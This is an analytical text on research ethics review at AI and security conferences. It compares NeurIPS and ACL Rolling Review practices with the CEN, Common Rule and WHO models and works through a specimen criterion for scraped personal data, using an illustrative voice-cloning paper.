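Authors can properly contest a decision only if they know which criterion they allegedly failed. If a reviewer tells the voice-cloning team only that its paper "raises a privacy concern", the team can do little more than say it takes privacy seriously. If the reviewer objects that the team neither asked for consent nor explained why it could not, the team can point to its explanation or admit that there is none.

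In 2022, NeurIPS reviewers flagged more than 112 papers in the main track without giving a reason. According to Luccioni and colleagues, reviewers could choose from a list of categories but could not add comments, and ethics reviewers sometimes found it hard to identify the problem. For 115 papers, reviewers had not chosen a category. The organisers checked all of these by hand and found no apparent ethical issue in 103.

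NeurIPS was more careful with the most serious cases. In the datasets track, the ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for four papers and gave the area chairs written justifications.

A stated criterion also helps reviewers. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) read the complete review histories of 25 papers that ICLR reviewers had flagged and that were later rejected or withdrawn. In several cases, the papers' authors treated the ethical concern as a dispute about the conventions of their discipline, not as a reason to change the research. A reviewer who could cite a rule that several venues had adopted would be harder to dismiss in this way.

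These examples are better evidence for requiring reasons than for a common standard. ACL Rolling Review has a published threshold, but its reviewers still left the justification blank on most flagged papers. A venue could also make its decisions contestable by publishing its own criteria and requiring reviewers to cite them. A common standard would also let authors show that another venue had interpreted the same clause differently.

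### Comparable records

Venues need to record the same things for a field to learn which review procedures work. NeurIPS's figures are hard to compare from year to year. In 2021, Bengio and colleagues counted 265 flagged papers among 9,122 submissions. Reviewers had marked 47 of these for research integrity, a category that mistakenly listed plagiarism as an example. For 2022, Luccioni and colleagues reported 419 flagged papers in the main track and 81 in the datasets track, for a total of 500, but a year later NeurIPS gave the 2022 figure as 474. The two totals probably cover different things. Comparing conferences is even harder because they use different categories of ethical concern on their forms.

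One senior security researcher told Hantke and colleagues that every program chair wants to try a few experiments and that conferences run too many "without evaluating them". This is one person's judgement, but Hantke and colleagues also found little empirical work on whether the procedures succeed and no explicit statement of their goals.

Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues (2022) had made a similar complaint about AI in *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research*, observing that venues were introducing ethics review largely without coordination. The eleven authors, who came from companies, universities and non-profit organisations, including Partnership on AI, made three requests.

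Srikumar and colleagues first asked venues to study the effects of ethics review and share what they learned. Organisers would survey authors and reviewers, and state the purpose of each requirement so that others could judge whether it worked. Few such studies existed. They cited one survey, which found that most researchers had spent less than two hours on the impact statement that NeurIPS required in 2020, and thought it was hard to know whether such a brief exercise had influenced anyone's research.

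They also wanted more experiments in more parts of the field, especially where research is close to uses such as policing and healthcare. They suggested that venues might start with voluntary review, which would give authors time to adjust and less incentive to game it.

Finally, they called for regular meetings at which conference organisers and journal editors could compare experiences with funders, social scientists, lawyers and public interest advocates. One of their models was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists worked out norms for research on recombinant DNA.

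Srikumar and colleagues thus wanted shared learning and continued experiment rather than one fixed rulebook. This is compatible with the view of the senior security researcher, who complained about the lack of evaluation but also said that experiments are good because people learn from them. If every conference had to follow the same text, there would be fewer procedures to compare. The learning argument therefore supports a common way of reporting results more strongly than common rules for judging papers.

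Some organisers already share their experience voluntarily. The chairs of the 2021 ethics committee at NAACL, a conference on language technology, published an account of their process partly to help later conferences. Such accounts are useful, but each set of chairs decides what to include, so different accounts may cover different information.

### Moving a paper to another venue

The last argument depends on the premise that an ethical objection protects people only if authors cannot escape it by taking the rejected paper to a venue with other rules. Machine learning researchers routinely resubmit rejected papers to other conferences, usually for reasons unrelated to ethics. NeurIPS, for example, accepted only about a quarter of submissions in 2021.

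Nishi and colleagues argue that rejection resets accountability because the original reviewers can no longer influence the paper and the next panel may not notice the same problem. In most of the 25 histories they read, only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern.

One proposal is that authors confidentially tell the new venue about earlier ethics flags, including each flag's category and whether they changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer could then assess the issue without revealing the earlier review, its scores or the previous venue to the ordinary reviewers. The new venue could still reach its own verdict. Participants in the 2022 workshop had suggested a simpler approach, in which authors submit their reviews from other venues with the paper.

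Medical regulators have already considered requiring disclosure of earlier ethics reviews. Inspectors at the US health department recommended this in 1998, after hearing of a few cases in which companies or researchers who were unhappy with one institutional review board (IRB) had switched to another without the new board knowing. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drug trials, later asked for public comments on the idea. It noted that the inspectors were worried that the second board would not know about the first, and that they had never called it wrong to seek a second review (FDA, 2002).

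The agency dropped the proposal four years later. According to the FDA's *Institutional Review Boards* (2006), the agency received 55 comments, most from people who had little or no first-hand knowledge of such cases and did not think them a significant problem. Many worried about the logistics of exchanging information, and commenters also feared extra work and delays. The FDA concluded that the practice either did not happen or was not serious enough to justify a rule.

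This history is a reason to worry about the burden on reviewers, since conferences are short of them too. It is weaker evidence that the problem is rare, because a board cannot report a case if it does not know about the earlier review. Unlike with medical boards, authors also regularly move between conferences, whether or not they want to avoid an ethical objection.

Two of the security researchers were not worried about rejected papers appearing elsewhere, because publications at lesser venues have "basically no impact" and count for little in a career. One hoped that lower-ranked conferences would eventually copy the leading ones. Their reasoning does not apply to the paper that moved from one top conference to another. Reducing the career benefit of a publication also does not help people harmed by a method once it is public.

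With common criteria, authors would have no incentive to look for a venue with lenient rules, but some papers could still pass because their reviewers were inattentive. Disclosure would help with inattentive reviewing even if venues kept their own criteria. It would work better with shared categories, since an ICML flag for legal compliance, for example, has no exact equivalent on the NeurIPS form.

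### A common process with flexible content

Many of the security researchers wanted stable, shared standards but also room to depart from any particular ethical framework. Hantke and colleagues conclude that ethics policies should follow a consistent process across conferences but remain flexible in content. They recommend that the community develop shared policies and teaching materials and set up a steering body to coordinate them.

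They want the content to stay flexible because ethical problems vary between research areas and a single framework may not suit researchers from different cultures. Categories based on research methods can also leave people out. One theorist, whose work fit none of the available categories, consulted related papers and language models for advice.

Every conference could ask authors the same few questions. Hantke and colleagues suggest the four questions in the 2026 USENIX Security guidelines, which cover stakeholders, impacts, mitigation and the decision to proceed. Conferences could also agree on how reviewers raise a concern and when authors may respond, while leaving each committee to judge whether the answers are good enough.

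If conferences followed the same steps and kept the same records but applied different criteria, they could compare the effects of those criteria, which is all that the argument about learning requires. Authors could also contest decisions, as long as the shared process required reviewers to cite a published criterion and gave authors a chance to reply.

A shared process would give authors only partial notice of how their work will be judged. They would know which questions to answer and where, which might have prevented many of the USENIX Security rejections in 2025, but the voice-cloning team still could not tell whether its reason for not seeking consent would be accepted. The process could also include disclosure of earlier flags, but authors could still move to a venue with more lenient criteria.

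Shared procedures alone would leave the demand for equal treatment largely unmet, because two committees could follow identical steps and still reach opposite decisions on the same paper. To meet it, venues would also have to agree on at least some of the practices that count as wrong. One researcher whom Amin and colleagues interviewed distinguished practices that everyone in the world would consider wrong from larger grey areas where views differ. Venues could start by agreeing on a short list of universally rejected practices and leave the grey areas to each committee.

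## What a recognised standard would need to contain

Reviewers could not work from a list of universally rejected practices alone, because organisers would still have to decide which papers to check against it, what evidence to request, and what to do with a paper that fails. A full standard would have twelve components: scope and trigger, criteria and threshold, evidence from authors, reviewers' competence and independence, conflicts of interest, time limits, possible outcomes, written reasons, appeal, follow-up, quality checks, and revision.

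### Three models from outside AI

The fullest template for procedure is *Ethics assessment for research and innovation* (2017) from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), whose members are Europe's national standards bodies. The document, CEN Workshop Agreement 17145-1, grew out of SATORI, a project the European Commission funded to harmonise ethics assessment. A workshop of interested parties agreed on the text, but it is not an official European standard. It is meant for ethics committees in any field, including units with a single ethics officer. Almost every clause uses "should", so a committee can adopt some parts and skip others.

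The US Common Rule is a better model for the approval criteria themselves, which it lists in section 46.111 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021).

The World Health Organization (WHO, 2023) has published a tool for assessing how well countries and committees oversee health research on people. WHO tested a draft in workshops in six cities, including Nairobi and Karachi. The tool includes 26 indicators for committees. For each one, WHO lists the evidence an assessor should examine and defines what counts as full, partial or no implementation. An outsider can therefore compare a committee's conduct with the published criteria.

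### What comes under review and what counts as a problem

A standard's scope determines which questions reviewers may raise. If the standard doesn't define it, one reviewer of a voice-cloning paper may examine only how the team obtained its recordings, while another examines only what criminals could do with the model. CEN asks each committee to define what it assesses, in which fields and with what aims. The committee should also decide whether to judge scientific quality. Bad science wastes resources and can produce false information, but judging quality takes extra effort and expertise. Plagiarism and fabrication concern a researcher's behaviour rather than the project plan, so CEN normally leaves them to research integrity boards.

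The trigger for an ethics review determines which projects get one. At AI conferences, it is usually an ordinary reviewer's doubt. CEN's agreement suggests a more consistent trigger. Under the agreement, extra principles apply when a project meets what CEN calls special conditions, such as using personal data or human stem cells, or having possible military applications. Authors can check most of these conditions before they submit, and two people reading the same paper would usually agree on whether it meets them.

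Triggers based on facts would also flag far more papers, because much machine learning research uses web data containing personal information. CEN's answer is a screening step in which researchers first assess the ethics of their own project. One or two committee members then note which issues the researchers have resolved and which they have missed, and suggest a decision. This leaves the full committee free to spend its time on the sensitive cases.

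Once a project is under review, the reviewer needs a question to answer and a threshold for the answer. Under the Common Rule, a review board may approve a study only if it determines that:

- the researchers minimise risks to subjects through sound design and, where appropriate, by using procedures that the subjects are already undergoing for diagnosis or treatment
- the risks are reasonable in relation to any benefits to the subjects and the importance of the expected knowledge
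- the selection of subjects is equitable
- the researchers will seek informed consent as the rule requires
- they will document that consent, unless the board has properly waived documentation
- where appropriate, they will monitor the data to keep subjects safe
- where appropriate, they will protect subjects' privacy and the confidentiality of the data

Studies of people who are vulnerable to coercion, such as prisoners, need additional safeguards. The Justice Department's version of the rule still opened with the same requirements in July 2026, according to *Criteria for IRB approval of research* in the eCFR, an online edition of federal regulations.

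A review board has to find that a study meets every applicable requirement, so missing information counts against the researchers. At a conference, by contrast, a paper passes unless someone notices a problem and convinces the program chairs that it is serious. A team that says nothing about protecting its recordings should fail board review, but its paper might pass at a conference because no one noticed the omission.

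The Common Rule leaves much to judgement, since it does not define a "reasonable" risk or "adequate" privacy protection. It does define minimal risk, which helps to determine how closely a board must examine a study. A study poses minimal risk if the probability and magnitude of the harm it might cause are no greater than those people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations and tests. Researchers have little influence over these ordinary risks, but they can shift the current norms of their field, which ACL Rolling Review uses as its baseline.

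A standard for AI research would need to add at least one criterion to the seven, covering foreseeable uses of the results. The seven criteria leave out long-range effects, such as people using a voice-cloning model for fraud after publication, which is the main worry about such a model.

CEN's principles do extend to later uses, but most of them lack a threshold. In computer science, for example, researchers should "consider" whether their work could widen social inequalities or have military applications. CEN also asks committees to adopt a method for weighing benefits against harms, and describes four ways to resolve a conflict between principles. A committee can:

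- compare the total good and bad consequences
- treat individual rights as limits on what others may do
- let experience and moral intuition decide which principle takes precedence in the case at hand
- narrow a general principle until it no longer conflicts with the other

The CEN agreement lets committees choose among these methods, so two committees can follow it and reach opposite decisions on the same case. One that compares consequences might approve the voice-cloning model because it could help patients who have lost their voices, while one that starts from rights might refuse it because the recorded speakers never agreed to take part.

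A standard would need to specify what authors must disclose, because otherwise a reviewer cannot tell whether a team ignored consent or merely failed to mention it. CEN recommends a standard application form with eight topics, including methods, consent procedures, data protection and the people the project affects. The form should be as long as the project warrants, so one or a few questions about social responsibility may be enough for basic research. NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review use checklists. ACL Rolling Review tells ethics reviewers to consider the checklist but adds that the paper "should stand on its own".

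### Who reviews

NeurIPS's 2026 call for ethics reviewers gives the dates and workload but does not mention any expertise that volunteers need. Unless the organisers match papers to reviewers' skills, an expert on algorithmic bias could assess a copyright question, and the paper's authors would not know.

CEN recommends that every committee include at least one person from each of five backgrounds: science or technology, ethics, law, the eventual users of the research, and the lay public. Lay members should serve for a limited time so that they keep an outsider's view, and there should be enough of them that the experts cannot ignore them. The committee should also keep records showing that its members are competent. WHO, which has more detailed expectations about training, recommends that members study research methods, regulations and the ethics of new technologies, among other subjects,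 and that the course assess their understanding.

A large conference would need many ethics reviewers to give every flagged paper a panel with all five backgrounds. At five papers per person, NeurIPS would need at least 101 ethics reviewers to give one review to each of the 502 papers that reviewers flagged in 2023, and 502 ethics reviewers to give each paper a panel of five. It would need fewer people if a standing panel with all five backgrounds reviewed the hardest cases and single reviewers handled the rest.

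Competent reviewers also need protection from pressure. For committees inside research organisations, CEN recommends that the members elect their own chair, that the chief executive stay off the committee, and that scientists not choose the lay members by themselves. Its rule that only a unanimous decision of the entire membership can remove a member seems to go too far because, read literally, it lets a member who has broken the rules veto their own removal. WHO's version is more workable, with a written process that allows early removal only for a substantial breach of duty.

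Reviewers with a stake in the result are a separate danger. NeurIPS hides papers from reviewers who have shared an institution with an author in the past three years, and it requires people to declare family ties, doctoral supervision and recent co-authorship. The 2026 handbook applies these rules to authors, ordinary reviewers and chairs. It does not list ethics reviewers among them, although it describes them as effectively joining a paper's committee.

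The NeurIPS definition of a conflict of interest also doesn't mention financial interests. Suppose an ethics reviewer owns shares in a speech technology company and receives a paper from a competitor. The reviewer could use a general option to report any other conflict that would compromise fairness, but NeurIPS has no specific rule that shares count as a conflict. It is stricter with authors, who must disclose their funding and competing financial interests if their paper is accepted.

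CEN's conflict-of-interest policy covers shares in a company that funds the research, competing research proposals and the interests of the committee's own institution, and it can set a monetary threshold. Committee members, consultants, guests and administrative staff all disclose conflicts regularly. A separate audit body decides whether a person with a conflict may review the project, join the discussion or vote, and penalties can include removal from the committee. CEN wants the policy to be public, which would let authors who suspect that a rival blocked their work check which interests the reviewer had to declare.

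### From deadline to appeal

If an ethical objection arrives after the authors' last chance to reply, they will find it hard to answer and may not have time to fix the problem. WHO expects committees to set a time frame for each type of review and to give written reasons for any delay. It also expects members to have enough time to read the documents before a meeting. An assessor can give the top rating only if there is evidence that the committee generally keeps to its schedule. CEN asks only for procedures that make clear to researchers how long a review will take.

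NeurIPS publishes exact dates, which is better than a general promise. But according to its call for reviewers, the main ethics review period in 2026 overlapped with ICML for six days. Some of the people most likely to volunteer would have been at ICML when they were supposed to be reviewing.

A standard should also list the possible outcomes. Otherwise, reviewers who agree about a problem can still recommend anything from an extra sentence to rejection. In CEN's scheme, a committee with binding powers can approve a project, ask for amendments, or reject it and halt the work. An advisory committee can recommend the same three outcomes. A committee that wants amendments should discuss the issues with the researchers.

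Under the Common Rule, one experienced board member can approve a low-risk study alone, but only the full board can reject it. A conference could similarly let one ethics reviewer clear a flagged paper but require a panel's agreement to recommend rejection.

Conferences review research that is already complete, so they also need outcomes that review boards do not. If NeurIPS rejected the voice-cloning paper, the team would still have the recordings and the model. A list of outcomes for AI research should therefore include measures such as deleting part of a dataset or restricting access to a model.

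The authors need written reasons whatever the outcome. CEN adds that the justification for each decision should include minority opinions. The discussion stays confidential, at least under the Chatham House rule, which forbids revealing who said what. The authors can therefore learn that a reviewer disagreed, but not which one.

In the United States, a review board's minutes must give the number of votes for and against, the number of abstentions, and a summary of the disputed issues and how the board resolved them. Federal officials can inspect the minutes, but the rule does not require the board to send them to the researcher.

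If nobody records dissent, a three-to-two decision looks the same as a unanimous one. The authors cannot tell that their argument nearly succeeded, and the organisers cannot identify the criteria on which reviewers repeatedly disagree.

At NeurIPS, authors may not learn how much an ethics review affected the decision. Area chairs have to explain their recommendations, but no specific rule requires them to say why they followed or set aside the ethics advice. For technical reviews, NeurIPS has a rule that an area chair who wants to overrule unanimous reviewers should justify this as thoroughly as in a full review. The organisers could extend that rule to ethics reviewers. This would leave open whether outsiders should also be able to read the reasons.

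The three models differ most on appeals. CEN considers a right of appeal necessary to correct mistakes, and recommends letting researchers resubmit a proposal to another ethics committee. WHO wants national law to prevent anyone from overruling a committee's refusal, unless a regulator or court finds an abuse of authority. Under the Common Rule, researchers can respond to a refusal, but their institution's officials cannot approve a study that the board has not approved.

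WHO is concerned that an institution could undermine a committee's independence by pushing through a study it wanted, while CEN is concerned that the committee could make errors. A second ethics panel could hear appeals and correct errors without giving executives any power over the result, although WHO's wording, read strictly, would exclude even this. The second panel should receive the first decision, so that researchers appeal openly rather than look for a committee that does not know about the earlier refusal.

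The NeurIPS handbook provides no appeal after a rejection on ethical grounds. Authors can revise and resubmit, but because the conference is annual, they have to wait about a year even if the reviewers were mistaken.

### After the decision

A condition has little force if nobody checks whether the authors met it. CEN recommends that committees monitor the projects they have assessed, require annual and final reports, and report non-compliance to the funder or the relevant authority. Under the Common Rule, a board reviews many ongoing studies at least once a year and can suspend a study that does not follow the board's requirements.

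NeurIPS reserves the right to investigate a paper even after publication and provides an address for reporting violations. But it has no routine for following up, so it relies on someone noticing a breach and reporting it. A conference could check many conditions with little effort. For example, if the voice-cloning team promised to keep its recordings private, an organiser could look at the final paper and the team's download page before publication.

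Organisers should also check their own work. CEN recommends regular self-evaluation that includes the views of the people affected, and evaluation by a third party. WHO has published an independent evaluation of its Ethics Review Committee that covers 2018 to 2023 and examines, among other things, the committee's relevance, effectiveness and efficiency.

For continuing improvement, CEN suggests the plan-do-check-act cycle, which is also part of ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management. Conference organisers could plan by choosing an aim, such as finding serious privacy problems that ordinary reviewers miss, and deciding how to measure success and who is responsible. They would then provide the people and training the plan requires, and run the review. To check the result, they would ask independent reviewers to read a random sample of papers that nobody flagged. If these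 reviewers found many serious privacy problems, the organisers would act by changing the trigger or the training, and start again the next year.

In the checking stage, CEN asks committees to assess how far any changes are due to their own procedure. A randomised experiment could show this, but a count of flags cannot. NeurIPS has the necessary experience, since its program chairs regularly run such experiments on other parts of the review process. As another test, WHO suggests comparing the risks that a committee predicted with the harms that studies later reported. This would be harder for AI venues because authors do not routinely report harms after publication.

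Finally, a standard has to change without surprising the people who rely on it. The Code of Federal Regulations, for example, requires agencies to re-examine what counts as identifiable private information at least every four years, in consultation with experts on re-identifying people in data. It also requires the health secretary to evaluate the list of studies eligible for expedited review at least every eight years, and to publish any changes for public comment.

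When the government revised the rule, research that a board had approved before 21 January 2019 stayed under the old requirements unless the institution chose to switch. An AI standard could do the same for data collection. A team that gathered recordings under one edition would not have to meet a stricter consent rule introduced while it was training its model. However, this could allow a practice to continue for years after reviewers had recognised it as harmful, so the exemption would need an end date or an exception for serious harm.

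### What the documents cover

The table compares the twelve components with the 2026 NeurIPS handbook and call for ethics reviewers, ACL Rolling Review's guidelines on ethics reviewing and flagging, and the CEN agreement. "Gap" means these documents contain no rule on the point, although the organisation may have one elsewhere. "Partial" means an important element is missing.

| Component | NeurIPS | ACL Rolling Review | CEN |
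|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and trigger | Eight risk areas; reviewers and area chairs flag | Substantial issues under the ACL code; reviewers and action editors flag | Committee defines its scope; self-assessment, then screening |
| Criteria and threshold | Partial: flag if the concern would justify rejection; little on how to decide | Increased risk outside the field's norms | Partial: long lists of principles, few thresholds |
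| Evidence from authors | Checklist | Checklist and paper | Standard form with eight topics |
| Competence and independence | Gap: open sign-up, no stated expertise | Gap | Five backgrounds; records of competence |
| Conflicts of interest | Partial: ethics reviewers and financial interests not named | Gap | Public policy with an audit body |
| Time limits | Exact dates | Gap | Partial: clear expectations, no figures |
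| Outcomes | Partial: advice, or rejection in extreme cases | Partial: reviewer suggests a remedy | Approve, amend or reject |
| Written reasons and dissent | Partial: authors see reviews; no rule on explaining departures from advice | Partial: reasons tied to the code; nothing on dissent | Written justification with minority opinions |
| Appeal | Gap: response before the decision only | Gap | Appeal, including to another committee |
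| Follow-up | Partial: can investigate, no routine check | Gap | Monitoring and regular reports |
| Quality checks | Partial: experiments on review in general | Partial: sample good and bad reviews | Self-evaluation and outside evaluation |
| Revision | Partial: numbered version, no timetable | Gap: notes only that norms change | Partial: continuous improvement, no timetable |

The two AI venues have put most of their effort into the stages up to the reviewer's report. The CEN agreement covers the later stages well, but a reviewer relying on it alone would often not know how serious a problem must be before it counts against a project.

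### A specimen criterion for scraped personal data

Scraped data, which are copied automatically from websites, are a good test of a standard because the existing documents treat them very differently. The Common Rule exempts research on public data about people, while NeurIPS asks for consent or an explanation. CEN accepts public availability as a basis for reusing data but wants researchers to consider whether the information is sensitive.

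The following criterion is an illustration of the form that a complete rule could take. No venue has adopted it.

- Trigger: The authors used data that they or others scraped from websites, and someone could identify living people from the data, for example by name, face or voice. Authors declare this when they submit, and any reviewer can raise it later.
- Question: Did the authors have a good reason to use the data without consent, and did they keep the risk to the people in the data as low as the research allowed?
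- Evidence: Authors list the websites and the dates of collection. They explain whether they asked for consent and, if not, why not. They describe any sensitive material, how they store the data, what they plan to release and how a person can ask them to remove a record.
- Threshold: The paper passes if it meets all four conditions. (a) Anonymous data, or data from people who had agreed, would not have answered the research question. (b) The authors asked for consent, or could not reasonably have contacted the people concerned. (c) Anyone could view the data without an account, and the authors removed material about children, health or sexuality unless they had consent to use it. (d) The release does not make anyone easier to identify or contact than the original website did.
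- Outcomes: If the paper meets every condition, the reviewers clear it. If the authors can repair a failure before publication, the reviewers recommend acceptance on stated terms. If the authors cannot or will not repair it, a panel considers whether to recommend rejection. The reviewers name the condition at issue in every case.

The voice-cloning paper can serve as an example, with some invented details. The team scraped 40,000 public videos, including 600 in which patients talk about their illnesses, and plans to release the recordings with the model. The decision might read:

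> We recommend acceptance on three terms. Condition (a) is met because the authors show that a model trained on recordings from consenting speakers fails on many accents. Condition (b) is met because most speakers gave no contact details. Condition (c) is not met because 600 videos concern the speakers' health. The authors must delete these and retrain the model. Condition (d) is not met because copies would stay online after a speaker had taken a video down. The authors must release links instead of recordings and remove a link if the speaker asks. One reviewer would reject the paper because the model may reproduce the voices of people in the training data. The authors may appeal within 14 days. An organiser will check the final paper and the download page before publication.

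The decision does not deal with fraud, which would need its own criterion on misuse.

Under this criterion, unlike under the NeurIPS code, the team knows in advance what it must show when explaining why it did not seek consent. Reviewers would still disagree at times. One might doubt that better performance on some accents amounts to a need for scraped data, but the dispute would be about condition (a), and the team could respond with further results. The dissenting reviewer has found a weakness in the criterion itself, because condition (d) does not specify how to test what a model might reveal. If that dissent recurred, the organisers would have a reason to revise the text.

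The terms could also be expensive to meet. Retraining a small speech model may take days, but retraining a very large one could cost more than the team can afford. A milder version might let the team keep the model but restrict access to it, though the patients' voices would remain in the training data.

### What can be uniform and what depends on the field

Condition (c) would cause trouble in some fields. Researchers who study how people discuss depression online, for example, need the posts that the condition would remove. A venue for such work might allow sensitive public posts if the authors published no quotation that someone could trace to its writer with a search engine. The threshold would change, but the trigger, the question and much of the evidence could stay the same.

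Health research has a precedent for separating review procedures from ethical principles. The ten standards in WHO's *Standards and operational guidance for ethics review of health-related research* cover the review process, and WHO takes no position on how committees should resolve particular dilemmas. CEN similarly sets procedures for all committees and adds an annex of principles for six groups of fields, under which work that spans two fields should follow the principles of both. For computer science, CEN cites the 2013 companion to the Menlo Report as an example of existing guidelines.

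Most of the procedure could be the same across AI venues. Speech and robotics venues both need to give authors written reasons and a way to appeal, and both need rules on conflicts of interest, checks on promised changes and dated versions of the text. Lists of risks and thresholds have to vary more, because a security conference needs detailed rules for experiments on live systems that would hardly ever apply to papers on machine learning theory.

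A common standard could set general requirements for time limits and panel membership and leave the details to each venue. It could require every venue to publish a deadline for ethics reviews and guarantee authors a chance to reply, without fixing the number of days. It could also require panels to have access to legal expertise without having a lawyer review every paper.

Venues would also have to agree on the role of national law. ACL Rolling Review tells its reviewers not to rely on it. CEN expects committees to check whether a project complies with the relevant law, and lets cultural factors make requirements stricter than the law or accepted international guidelines, but not weaker. A committee following CEN could therefore raise a legal objection to a scraping project that an ACL reviewer would have to set aside. A common standard could at least require each venue to state which approach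 it takes.

Local variation need not undermine a standard if the changes are public. The University of Nevada, Reno's *DHHS Regulations*, a policy updated in August 2026, applies the Common Rule's approval criteria to federally regulated research and allows the review board to adapt them for minimal-risk studies outside federal rules. An AI venue could adopt a common standard on similar terms and publish each threshold it changed and why. Without such a list, outsiders could not tell whether reviewers had deliberately adapted a rule or ignored it.

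## The case for leaving ethics review to local judgement

Defenders of local judgement think a venue shouldn't have to start from a common standard, even if it can adapt the standard and publish its changes. In their view, the people who run a conference or committee know their field best and should decide each case on its merits, with general principles as a guide. They can accept published procedures and deadlines, but they object to shared criteria that fix in advance what counts as a problem and what the consequences should be.

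Supporters of local judgement argue that norms in a young field are unsettled, that reasonable committees may differ, that laws and values vary between countries, and that fixed rules make people comply without thinking. The last claim is a prediction about how researchers behave, and NeurIPS and USENIX Security have both, in effect, tested it.

### Norms that are still changing

A standard written too early can lock in a mistake. In 2022, NeurIPS reviewers argued about whether researchers may download data from public repositories to train models, and about how copyright can or should be enforced. Luccioni and colleagues report that the conference's guidelines were too general to cover every such case. If the organisers had written an answer into a standard that other conferences then adopted, the field would have been stuck with whichever opinion prevailed that year.

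Many security researchers also doubt that anyone can measure ethical quality. Hantke and colleagues asked their interviewees to rate possible reforms, and a badge for papers with especially thorough ethical considerations scored lowest, at 2.45 out of 5, mainly because participants thought ethics too subjective for clear criteria. Precedent is an unreliable guide too. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) warns authors that an action that was ethical in the past may no longer be, because technology and knowledge change.

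The best reply is that some norms have already settled. Hantke's interviewees described coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell a manufacturer about a security flaw before they tell the public, as the area where their community has the most experience and could write the most rules. The 2026 USENIX guidelines set a default that researchers should disclose a flaw as soon as they discover it, unless they have clear and convincing reasons to think that a delay is better for the people affected. The conference may reject papers whose authors neither disclosed the flaw nor justified the delay. Interviewees wanted room for exceptions, because some vendors have broken agreements about timing and hardware makers need longer to fix a flaw, and the guidelines leave that room by letting authors justify a delay.

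Unwritten norms also favour insiders. According to Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, published ethics sections leave out many of the discussions that authors had. This makes it hard for newcomers to learn the field's conventions by reading papers. Senior researchers can learn them by serving on program committees, which most doctoral students cannot do. This is a good reason to write down the norms a field has already settled, though it doesn't justify a complete code.

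### Committees that reasonably differ

The classic defence of variation comes from medicine. Edwards, Ashcroft and Kirchin (2004), in *Research Ethics Committees*, opposed the view that committees should strive for complete consistency. They accepted that inconsistencies are bad when they result from irrationality, carelessness or conflicting interests, but argued that others are harmless or even worth encouraging.

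Edwards and colleagues gave three arguments for leaving ethics review to local judgement. First, they argued that it is not necessarily unfair to patients in one city if their committee refuses a trial that a committee in another city approves, even though they cannot take part. Second, they argued from moral pluralism that committees have no access to a single moral truth that their decisions are supposed to match, so disagreement between two committees doesn't prove that either is wrong. Third, they argued that the process of review matters morally as well as the outcome, because a committee that hears the researchers and debates their case does something worthwhile that it could not do if it only looked up the answer.

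The voice-cloning paper shows the appeal of leaving ethics review to local judgement. Two committees could read it with equal care and still disagree about whether the patients or the recorded speakers matter more. To make them agree, someone would have to impose a ranking of values that at least one of them rejects.

Edwards and colleagues did not establish how much variation is acceptable, or on which questions. Their argument about justice also applies poorly to AI conferences. Medical committees often serve different hospitals with different patients, whereas NeurIPS and ICML share many authors and reviewers. The people in a scraped dataset also have no particular tie to either conference. One security researcher, who supported a single ethics committee for the field's four leading conferences, told Hantke and colleagues, "We have the same reviewers". If conferences this similar reach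 opposite decisions on a paper, local circumstances are unlikely to explain the difference.

This reply doesn't defeat the argument from pluralism, because members of one community can hold different values. Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed 24 security researchers and found that they strongly wanted to do ethical research, but that there was little consistency in the values they considered, the frameworks they used or the decisions they reached. Differing values could explain this result, but so could a lack of guidance.

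Choosing between these readings requires separating considered disagreement from the careless kind that Edwards and colleagues wanted to eliminate. Nobody can do this if committees publish or record only their verdicts, so defenders of local judgement have good grounds of their own for wanting written reasons from every committee. The argument about process supports the same conclusion, since authors can hardly take part in a debate about their paper if they don't know what the objection is.

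### Laws and values in different countries

Ethics reviewers for NeurIPS 2022 raised questions about IRBs several times, in connection with informed consent, people's ability to withdraw from a dataset and the use of data across borders. According to Luccioni and colleagues, the organisers did not require IRB review because access to IRBs varies greatly between countries. A uniform requirement would have excluded careful researchers who had no board to apply to. Reviewers also asked how a conference can treat authors fairly when laws, regulations and ethics differ by country. Interviewees in the security study similarly worried that standard frameworks for ethical analysis might not reflect the cultural diversity of their field.

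However, leaving the decision to a conference does not mean that anyone will apply local values. If a Kenyan team submits a paper to NeurIPS, the reviewers may come from anywhere, and without written guidance they may well fall back on the rules they know from home. In ACL Rolling Review's sample of a bad review, for example, the reviewer judged annotators' pay by the British minimum wage. The written guidelines exist partly to prevent this.

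A rule can also accommodate different institutions if its drafters focus on its purpose. Under the 2026 USENIX guidelines, authors without access to an IRB say so if their study might need approval elsewhere. They must still analyse the ethics of their work, as must authors with IRB approval.

Real differences in values are harder to accommodate. People disagree, for example, about how much control someone should keep over a recording they posted publicly. Knowledge of the place where the study happened would help, but conferences would have to recruit reviewers who have it. One former program chair told Hantke and colleagues that ethics committees need more diversity of background and geography.

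### Compliance without thought

Luccioni and colleagues want conferences to attend to ethics "without unnecessarily burdening authors to follow rigid ethical protocols". They would rather establish norms that teach researchers about possible harms and misuse than impose penalties. The 2022 datasets track is an example. Of the 31 papers with confirmed ethical issues, two had minor problems, 25 had serious ones and four had severe ones. The ethics chairs went beyond advice only in the severe cases. Ethics reviewers often asked for better documentation of matters such as consent and privacy.

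A senior security researcher whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed warned that strict enforcement could backfire, as complex password policies did when they led people to reuse passwords and choose weaker ones. A system can check whether a password contains a digit but not whether its owner has used it elsewhere. Similarly, a program chair can quickly check whether a paper has an ethics section but not whether the authors thought about ethics before they began. People then do as little as they can to meet the requirement that is checked.

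Review boards can make the same mistake. Peer reviewers of the Linux kernel paper advised its authors to contact their IRB. According to Sri Ramulu and colleagues, the board decided that the work was not human subjects research, although the authors had experimented on the kernel's maintainers without their consent. The board may have applied its definition correctly, but its decision did not settle whether the experiment was acceptable.

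On the other hand, voluntary reflection may not reach those who need it most. One of Hantke's interviewees said that the worst ethical problems occur in papers by authors who "don't realize that ethics is applicable". Reviewers also miss problems. In 2022, the NeurIPS organisers searched for terms such as surveillance and facial recognition and found papers with clear ethical issues that no technical reviewer had flagged. A requirement might therefore be worthwhile even if some authors treat it as a formality, provided that it makes enough others think about ethics.

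### What authors wrote for NeurIPS in 2020

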